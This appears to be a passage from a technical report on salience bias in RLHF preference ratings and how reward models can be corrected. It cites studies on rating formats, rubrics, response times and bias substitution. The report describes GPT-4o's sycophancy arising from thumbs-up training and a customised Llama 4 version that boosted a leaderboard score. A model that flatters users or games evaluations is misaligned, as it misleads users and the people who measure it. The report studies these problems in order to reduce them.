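An invented example illustrates OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points above. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × 2). If they count for 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead. If both answers start out equally likely, training with t = 0.1 would lead the model to give the flattering answer 2% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. A moderate change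 in the weighting of the signals can therefore change the model's behaviour abruptly.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery users grow tired of, but less with false beliefs they keep.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought any training on thumbs-up data was risky. OpenAI defended thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The two positions are compatible, since a developer could train only on the thumbs-down ratings.

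The case is weak evidence for salience bias in particular, because OpenAI did not test whether the more noticeable compliments earned more approval.

### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

The second case involved votes on a public leaderboard. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (now Arena). The score, which ranked second, belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download.

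Three days later, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. It released more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons for the public to inspect and tightened its rules.

Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers than the concise public one. Users noticed that the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena ranked the public version below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly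 don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

This case is the closer of the two to salience bias, because length and emoji are visible at a glance. The experimental version also dropped in rank when Arena adjusted for style, sentiment and emoji. But Meta did not explain in its announcement how it had tuned the model, and the two versions may have differed in substance as well as style. Some voters may also have wanted a livelier chatbot. If so, their votes were accurate, and the mistake was to treat the score as a measure of the public model.

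A developer can also raise its score by testing many private versions and releasing only the best. Arena estimates that luck in picking the winner adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It concludes that any larger gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, but that follows only if votes measure quality. A developer who tests 16 versions and releases the one with the most votes is selecting in the same way as with the 16 answers. If voters overweight strikingness, part of the winner's lead may come from that bias. New votes won't remove that part, because the new voters are likely to share the bias.

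## Changing how ratings are collected

Developers have to change the rating task to get less biased ratings. Many changes either reduce the weight raters give to striking features or help raters notice less obvious ones, but don't do both.

### Side by side or one at a time

A designer first decides whether raters see two answers together or score each one alone. Psychology research on joint evaluation suggests that comparing answers should help raters notice omissions but may also lead them to exaggerate trivial differences.

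*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that human judgments of the same answers depend on how they are collected. The study collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers and, separately, choices between pairs of those answers, with "equal" as an option. The two methods agreed on only 41% of 500 pairs.

Most of the disagreement involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners in 14% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. Some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between raters, who often differed even when they used the same method.

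The rating format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on AI-generated scores and another on AI-generated pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the score-trained model raised the win rate by 5.3 points and the choice-trained model raised it by 11.2. When people scored each answer on its own, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points, respectively. A team that trains and tests in the same format may therefore overestimate its progress.

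This study doesn't establish which format is less biased. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested that more directly, but with AI judges. They took the answer a judge had ranked lower and rewrote it to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared answers, and in 9% when it scored them one at a time.

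In another test, both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well, and the judges were told to consider nothing else. The judges gave the answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. A tie was the correct result here, but a scale that produces so many ties may also hide real differences.

For faults that are easy to miss, the best evidence from human raters favours comparing outputs over judging them one at a time. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge news translations in three formats. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or picked the better of two without marking errors. The same three people judged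 each text in every format.

The translators marked errors that appeared in both translations more consistently when they saw the two together. Consistency rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. They also found more accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English texts when they saw translations side by side. Picking the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, but it was worse at capturing subtle differences.

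A sensible compromise is to show raters both answers and ask them to mark specific errors in each before choosing. Song and colleagues did not vary layout, so their results can't show whether marking errors also makes raters less swayed by headings.

### Separate scores, rubrics and checklists

A single overall score doesn't show whether a rater considered correctness. Separate scores for correctness, completeness and style should draw raters' attention to less noticeable features, although Hosking and colleagues found that a general impression can still influence the answers to specific questions.

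A team can also collect both ratings and pairwise preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from the chip company Nvidia, added pairwise preferences and written reasons to a dataset that already had ratings. A reward model trained with a combination of the two methods scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and ranked first among more than 140. The test doesn't isolate salience bias, but the written reasons could help an auditor do so by showing whether any rater mentioned the notice period. Writing reasons does take raters extra time.

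A rubric goes further by listing what to check. Raters agree fairly well when each item is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether an answer had one named fault and agreed on 88.9% of 90 cases. Their kappa was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people sorted answers into five levels with a kappa of only 0.45. Merging the five levels into yes or no raised kappa to 0.68 but no longer distinguished a partial correction from a full one.

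AI judges can apply a rubric cheaply, but they may interpret it differently from people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), when experts found that an answer failed a rubric item, AI judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. The judges were stricter overall, probably because they gave less credit when an answer partly met an item. They could flag possible failures for a person to check.

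A rubric can also create salience bias by drawing attention to what it lists. The fault-tree research suggests that raters will give too little weight to anything left out. Even a complete rubric can mislead if it gives every item equal weight. Suppose a rubric for the contract letters has ten items worth one point each. The polished letter meets all of them except the item about the notice period, and the plain letter meets seven, including that one. The polished letter wins 9 to 7 even though every rater marks every item correctly.

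The designer can prevent this with a rule that a letter omitting the notice period can't win. A final open question, such as "What matters most that this list leaves out?", lets raters report anything the designer missed. Both steps require someone who understands the task, and a new kind of request may need a new rubric.

### Matching length and layout

Raters can't favour an answer for its headings if both answers have the same headings. Matching answers on features like this should therefore reduce the extra weight raters give to striking features, but it won't make them read the material they need to check an answer, such as a contract.

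The evidence from human raters is limited. Bansal and colleagues capped answers at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, and found no discernible difference in average length between chosen and rejected answers. That would be expected if matching works, but they had no comparison group with longer answers, so the cap may not explain the result.

Matching requires someone to check that the rewriting hasn't changed the content, and it hides any real benefit of good layout. Raters could instead choose between plain-text versions first, then choose again after seeing the original layout. The difference between their two choices would show how much layout influenced them, although some raters may stick with their first choice to appear consistent.

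### Time allowed and time taken

More time should help raters notice quiet features, but only if they use it to look for them. A model from psychology called drift diffusion shows why. In this model, a rater accumulates evidence for each answer, with random fluctuations, until one side reaches a threshold. Let v be how much better answer A feels than answer B, and let c be how much evidence the rater requires. Then

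P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−2cv)

average decision time = c × tanh(cv) / v

The standard function tanh levels off at 1 for large inputs. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the scores multiplied by 2c.

Suppose the polished letter feels better by v = 0.25 to a rater who hasn't noticed the notice clause. With caution set at c = 1, the rater picks it 62% of the time. With c = 2, the rater takes almost four times as long and picks it 73% of the time. So in this model, greater caution makes a biased rater more consistently wrong. Extra time improves the verdict only if it changes v, for example if the rater uses it to open the contract. Telling raters to find the termination clause is therefore likely to help more than telling them to take ten minutes.

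The time a rater takes can also be informative. The table shows the model's predictions for a rater with c = 1. Time is in arbitrary units.

| How much better A feels (v) | Chance of picking A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

When v rises from 2 to 3, the choices hardly change, but the decision time falls by almost a third, so a developer can use time to distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one. In the model, subtracting B's share of the choices from A's and dividing by the average decision time gives v / c.

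Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved that using raters' response times as well as their choices can greatly reduce the data needed. For linear reward models, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error from using both grows much more slowly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest within groups, such as all those by one rater, so that a naturally slow rater doesn't distort the results. It needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the performance of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

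Both teams simulated the response times in these tests. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) comes closer to real use because it bases its simulations on three datasets of people's actual choices and response times. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when preferences were weak. The researchers also warn that crowd workers' attention may vary too much for their response times to be reliable.

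*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) extends the approach to groups of anonymous raters with different tastes. It notes that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, although recording them would be easy.

None of these methods removes salience bias. If a rater chose quickly without ever opening the contract, they would treat the choice as a strong preference and raise the polished letter's score further. Logging whether each rater opened the contract, and for how long, would be more useful for finding this error and would cost almost nothing.

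### Tools that point to evidence

A tool can find relevant evidence for raters, which should help most with features they easily overlook. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Crowd workers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The workers were right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right more often than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

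The researchers then gave different groups of workers different parts of the AI's output. The table shows accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What workers saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |

Showing people quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict led people to follow its mistakes. With evidence alone and several workers per sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%.

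In a later round, the same pool of workers had more practice and reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set without help. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Teams that use such a tool should therefore retest it as their raters improve.

These workers checked sentences that were in the text. The polished contract letter contains no false sentences, so the same tool would not flag it. A tool would have to list the contract's deadlines next to both letters to expose the omission.

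An AI critique can itself be salient, and may strengthen the bias it was meant to correct if, for example, it opens with a forceful complaint about the plain letter's tone and mentions the notice period last. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Designers can reduce this risk by showing quotations without a verdict. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. This requires raters to judge each item twice, but the change between their two verdicts is useful data.

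People can also guide an AI labeller instead of taking its advice. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI labels matched the original human labels on 75% of uncontroversial pairs, and new human labels matched the originals on 81%. An AI given human guidance and similar labelled examples matched the originals on 93%. However, the AI may partly have learned to copy the original raters' biases, which would raise agreement without improving the labels.

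### Who rates, and in what condition

Experts should be better at noticing subtle errors, as Wu and Aji's comparison suggested, but they cost more and still disagree with one another. Song and colleagues' professional translators never scored above 0.36 on a measure of agreement similar to kappa. Practice may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy. Google DeepMind's crowd workers improved by almost eight points between rounds, although some of the gain could be due to weaker workers leaving.

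The same person may also judge differently after hours of distressing work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and leave practical advice for later. In one of its illustrations, strain affects 20% of ratings and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer in those ratings by 15 percentage points, which moves an even split overall to 53% in favor of that answer.

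The paper proposes an audit to look for this pattern in a model's answers. Auditors would give the model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and sample at least five answers to each. They would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how often it validates them compared with how often it suggests a next step. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be strongest in answers to people in distress.

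The researchers have not yet run the audit on data. They plan a pilot on three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, and have set thresholds in advance, such as a kappa above 0.6 between automated labels and independent reference labels. But GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used to train that model, so a successful pilot would show only that the measurements work, not that strain had affected human raters.

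A company with its own raters could test this more directly by randomly assigning the same pairs to the beginning or end of a shift and recording what each rater had worked on earlier. This would make it easier to separate changes in what raters notice from changes in what they value.

### Which comparisons to repeat

Repeating a comparison after a few days shows how stable a rater's choices are, but requires one extra rating each time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran such a test, then dropped the "slightly better" ratings, which were inconsistent, from its main tests and kept only the "much better" ones. Dropping them reduces noise, but it may also discard pairs with an important difference that few people noticed.

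Choosing which pairs to compare as results come in can save many ratings. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated a tournament that favours pairs with uncertain results. They treat the value of comparing a pair again as p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This value is highest when p is 0.5. With 100 items, random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better than their method did with fewer than 2,500.

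This method would work less well if raters shared a bias. If 90% of raters pick the polished letter, another comparison has a value of only 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an even split, so the method will treat the question as nearly settled. Repeating the comparison can't reveal a mistake that most raters make every time. To find such mistakes, the team needs pairs for which it already knows the right answer.

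### A pilot with planted answers

The following pilot would measure salience bias before a team pays for a full set of ratings. The sample sizes and thresholds are suggestions.

1. Write 60 pairs of answers in which the quieter answer is better under the written instruction, as with the plain contract letter. Two experts with all the relevant documents must independently confirm each verdict.
2. Make a second version of each pair with matching length, layout and tone. Check that the content is unchanged and that the important difference is no easier to find.
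3. Recruit 120 raters and give each of them 20 of the planted pairs, ten in the original version and ten in the matched version. No rater sees both versions of a pair.
4. Give each rater five more pairs in which the more striking answer is better, and mix all 25 with ordinary work.

This produces 1,200 ratings of each version. The measure is the salience gap:

salience gap = share choosing the better answer in matched pairs − share choosing it in original pairs

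Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so 1,200 ratings carry less information than 1,200 independent ones. The standard correction, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also uses, divides the number of ratings by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings. With n = 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so each set is worth about 630 independent ratings. The margin of error for the gap is then about 5.5 percentage points. The final analysis should also account for differences between pairs, which could widen the margin.

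The team should choose its decision rule before seeing the results. It could redesign the task if the whole margin of error lies above 5 points, keep the task if the whole margin lies below 10, and otherwise recruit more raters. Even 5 points can matter because training can greatly enlarge a slight preference.

Suppose raters choose the better answer in 70% of matched pairs but only 52% of original pairs. The gap is 18 points, with a range of about 12.5 to 23.5, so the team should redesign the task. Raters also chose the worse answer in 30% of matched pairs, even though the layouts did not differ and the experts had agreed on every pair. Plain-text answers should reduce the gap, but raters probably also need the relevant clauses beside the answers, or more expertise.

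The team should then write new pairs, recruit new raters and randomly assign the raters to the old or new format. The pairs should again include some in which the more striking answer is also the better one. If raters using the new format get more of these wrong than raters using the old format, the redesign has taught them to distrust good presentation.

The first pilot's 3,000 planted ratings would take about 214 hours at 14 ratings an hour, roughly the pace in the second round of Google DeepMind's study. That estimate excludes the experts' time.

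## Correcting reward models after the ratings are in

Better rating tasks improve only new ratings. Replacing the ratings a developer already has may cost too much, so developers often try to correct the reward model instead. To do this, they need to know which features it overvalues and whether the bias came from the raters or arose in training.

### Where reward models and people disagree

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared people and models on pairs of altered answers. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers paired the two rewrites so that any side effects of AI rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

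Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers judged four of the features. Three of the researchers judged vagueness because those questions required expertise. Four open reward models scored the same pairs, and three commercial models acted as AI judges.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 48% of pairs, while people preferred it in 21%. They also scored the vaguer version higher in about 61% of pairs. For both jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. If the reward models' and people's choices on jargon had been independent, they would have differed on 49% of pairs, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which jargon-filled answers people would like.

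In the pairs that tested lists, the reward models chose the version with more structure about 90% of the time, and people chose it about as often. People chose the flattering version in about 50% of pairs, the reward models chose it slightly less often, and the AI judges chose it in 75% to 85%.

The researchers then looked for these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

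How much of a bias comes from the raters and how much from the model seems to depend on the feature. The reward models' preference for lists matches that of people, so a correction that removed it would move the models away from their raters. For length and jargon, however, the models chose the exaggerated version 26 to 27 percentage points more often than people did when judging the same pairs. Training had apparently turned a modest imbalance in the data into a stronger preference in the models.

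That gap is an inexact measure of the model's share of the bias. The people in this experiment had not labelled the training data. They had to justify every choice and could make at most three per study, so they may have been more careful than ordinary raters. The training data also combine several datasets, and not all of their labels come directly from people.

Agreement with people doesn't prove that a preference is sound, since nobody established how often a list improved an answer. People favoured structure more strongly in the altered pairs than the training data would suggest. The researchers think this may be because the feature was isolated and therefore more salient. Their explanation, which they did not test, fits the prediction that a visible contrast increases a feature's weight.

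### Training on contrasting pairs

The same researchers tried to repair the reward models with new examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Further training then taught the reward model that

score of chosen answer > score of rejected answer with the feature added

They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for disagreement.

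| Feature | Change in preference for exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The models' preference for each feature weakened, but their agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. Their scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also brought the models' preferences closer to people's on all three.

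A weakness of the method is that the added feature always belongs to the losing answer, so the training pairs include no case where a list or a technical term makes an answer better. The original models already matched people on lists, so there was little to correct there. A fairer set of pairs would include some in which the feature helps.

Contrasting pairs could also teach a reward model to value details that are easy to overlook. A developer could pair a contract letter that warns about the notice period with the same letter without the warning, and mark the first as better. This approach works only for omissions the developer has thought of.

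### Subtracting a feature's effect

A cheaper correction leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts its scores:

corrected score = original score − g × feature

Here g is the estimated effect of the feature on the score. A developer can set it by hand, as a fixed penalty per word, or estimate it by fitting a line to the scores of many answers.

The estimate is hard to get right, because striking answers may also be more useful. Suppose again that a score equals usefulness plus b times strikingness, with a standard deviation of 1 for each and a correlation of r between them. A line fitted to the scores has a slope of b + r, since it gives strikingness credit for any usefulness that comes with it. Subtracting the whole slope leaves

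usefulness − r × strikingness

The table shows the average gain in usefulness from picking the best of 16 answers when b = 1.

| Correlation r | No correction | Subtract the whole slope | Subtract only b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | +0.79 | +1.41 | +1.77 |
| 0 | +1.25 | +1.77 | +1.77 |
| +0.6 | +1.58 | +1.41 | +1.77 |

When striking answers tend to be more useful, subtracting the whole association between salience and votes does more harm than the original bias. Ideally, the correction would subtract only b, the part due to attention rather than value. Votes alone can't separate the two, so estimating b requires careful ratings of at least a sample of answers.

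In 2025 Zeyu Huang and colleagues published a more flexible version that subtracts a smooth curve instead of a straight line. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note that this method assumes true quality is unrelated to length. That assumption will often be wrong, because a longer answer may contain more information.

Evaluators use a similar adjustment to compare finished models. In length-controlled AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, and a regression estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. Arena adjusts its votes for style in much the same way. The AlpacaEval adjustment removes only part of the effect of length. When researchers told one model to write answers of different lengths and changed nothing else, its length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29%.

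### Separating quality from length inside the model

Instead of adjusting the final score, a developer can build a reward model that keeps quality and length apart. ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces two numbers:

total score = quality part + length part

Training fits the sum of the length and quality scores to the raters' choices. It also pushes the length score to correlate with the answer's length, and the quality score to be uncorrelated with that length. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score.

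ODIN reduced the correlation between its quality score and answer length to nearly zero, and language models trained with it scored better than others at the same answer length. Two teams later rebuilt ODIN and found no advantage over an uncorrected reward model. But one team compared answers of different lengths, and the other's training run may have failed, so these results don't settle whether ODIN has an advantage.

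Yuyan Bu and colleagues kept the length part of the reward and had the reward model learn how much it should count for each request, so that an essay can earn credit for length but a yes-or-no answer doesn't. Although the resulting language model gave shorter answers than one trained the ordinary way, an AI judge preferred its answers in 37% of comparisons and the other model's in 28%. These results come from a single training run.

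Another method edits the reward model's internal state. Before it produces a score, the model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. The developer compares long and short answers to the same requests to find the direction, v, in which their representations differ on average. With v scaled to a length of 1, the correction is

corrected h = h − (h · v)v

This removes everything the representation contains along that direction, including any information about quality, and the model computes its score from the rest.

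### Giving doubtful ratings less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, correct the training instead of the score. An AI judge reads each comparison and estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The rating then gets a weight w between 0 and 1:

w = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

log odds of choosing A over B = w × (score of A − score of B)

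The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. The weight plays the same role in the formula as a, the strength of attention, does in Xing's model. But the formula has no default, so it treats a biased choice as weak evidence about value when the choice may point the wrong way.

Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks a sound one. With equal weights, the best fit puts the biased answer 1.1 points ahead. If the judge gives the three biased choices D = 0.8 and the sound choice D = 0.2, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the sound answer ends up about 1.9 points ahead. At this three-to-one ratio, the sound answer leads whenever its rating has more than three times the weight of each biased rating.

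Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. The larger of their two datasets had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, they paired a sound answer with a biased one and simulated the raters' labels. Usually, three labels favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the sound answer. The table shows how often the trained language models gave the sound answer.

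| Biased labels per sound label | Equal weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on mostly biased labels therefore removed almost all of its ability to answer these questions soundly, while training with adjusted weights improved on the original model. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

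The method depends on the judge's ability to recognise the bias. Compared with ordinary training, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's estimates where they were consistently wrong, and chose k and θ using labelled data.

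This is only indirect evidence about salience bias. No human rated anything, and most of the biases were errors of reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy, the sunk cost fallacy and neglect of sample size. None of the tests varied headings, length or tone. A multiple-choice question also states both the sound and the biased answers, whereas the fault in the polished contract letter is an omission. To mark a vote for that letter as biased, the AI judge would have to find the notice clause itself, and a judge that could do that reliably could just label the pair correctly instead.

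Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since the method lets an AI model discount what people said they preferred. The risk is smallest when the question has a right answer, as theirs did. On matters of taste, the model could easily misclassify an unusual preference as a bias.

### When the correction creates another problem

The main objection to all these methods is that reducing one bias may worsen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They demonstrated it with a small Llama model and a popular open reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward model's score for every 100 tokens in an answer, trained four models at each setting, and tested them on new questions.

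| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The larger penalty shortened answers by 17%, as intended, and did no harm on multiple-choice questions. But on open questions, the model was right much less often and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems.

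Training without the length penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the damage to reward models favouring confident wording and the penalty discouraging the qualifications that express doubt. Separate evidence supports both parts of this explanation. Reward models score an answer higher when someone adds a higher confidence figure to it, and language models sometimes write more when they are uncertain.

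The explanation is still an inference, because the researchers did not test whether the reward model's tendency to favour confident answers caused the change. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so lost accuracy accounts for most of the increase in overconfidence. The researchers also did not test whether the penalised models refused more questions. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain too, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The study covered only one reward model and one language model.

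Length penalties might also encourage flattery, because answers that endorse a person's behaviour can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the post. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the experiment with the Llama model.

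### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They might confirm that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still picks the better answer as often as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can guarantee a good result after training, even if the developer knows the true value of every answer in the set.

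The reason is that training affects features that go together in the starting model's own answers. Rewarding length also increases whatever tends to accompany length. In a simple case where all features follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, removing a reward of g for length changes the trained model's averages as follows:

change in confidence = −(g / t) × correlation of length with confidence

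change in usefulness = −(g / t) × correlation of length with usefulness

These correlations depend on the starting model, so a fixed test set doesn't reveal them. The table adapts the example in the proof, with g = 1 and t = 1. Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, and only the starting model differs.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with usefulness | Change in confidence | Change in usefulness | Outcome |
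|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The proof shows that a fixed test can miss these differences, not that it usually does. If the test answers come from the starting model itself, a developer can estimate the effects of training by giving more weight to answers that training would favour. This estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers the starting model rarely wrote. Accuracy on a fixed test does partly predict results. In a study by Xueru Wen and colleagues, reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the models were used to pick the best of several answers, and 0.61 when they were used in training.

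Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to every request. Huang and colleagues' curve reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. Among answers to the same request, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Only answers to the same request compete with each other, so the correlation across all answers is the wrong measure of whether the correction worked.

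The curve changed length-controlled win rates by less than two percentage points, raising them for two reward models, lowering them for two and making no clear difference for the fifth. On school mathematics, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Editing the internal state did better, with higher win rates for four of the five models. However, some of the same researchers had developed the editing method, and they ran the curve at a standard setting without tuning it.

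Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models or training. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, including the two that the group retested. Twelve others reported better quality after training or selection but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of new outputs. Many of these corrections may work well, but none of the 30 works reported enough evidence to certify success by the group's standard.

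### How to check a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend judging a correction by the outputs it produces. A developer could apply their advice as follows.

1. Before making the correction, list the surface features to track. They suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and it makes sense to add formatting and refusals.
2. Choose a measure of true quality that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as checked correctness or the considered judgement of experts. For contract letters, it should include how often the letter mentions the notice period.
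3. Train two copies of the same language model with identical settings, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. As a cheaper first test, use each reward model to pick the best of many answers.
4. Have both copies answer requests that neither saw in training. Measure quality and every feature on the list.
5. Repeat the training several times and with at least one starting model from a different family. Report each result separately, because an average could hide a failure.

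The comparison leads to one of six results. The developer should set margins of error in advance, because small differences will appear by chance.

| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Other surface features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| Same | No practical effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

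The right-hand column includes changes in either direction. A correction for length that also reduced flattery would count as having a side effect, so the developer should check which way each feature moved before deciding whether the change is a problem.

A correction can also appear to work just by shrinking all the scores. In the earlier example, a striking answer leads by half a point, and a model trained with t = 0.1 produces it 99% of the time. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but reduces that figure to 92%, as doubling t would. The developer should therefore compare the spread of scores before and after the correction, and rescale the scores if the spread has changed.

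If quality falls after the full correction, the next step is to subtract only a quarter, half or three quarters of the estimated effect. If quality improves at one of these settings, the full correction was too large. If none helps, the feature was probably informative about quality, and the developer needs a different correction or new ratings.

A clean result covers only the features on the list. A model could learn to invent quotations without any change in the length, confidence or flattery of its answers. Someone should read a sample of the new outputs alongside the documents they refer to, and add any new fault to the list before the next round of training.
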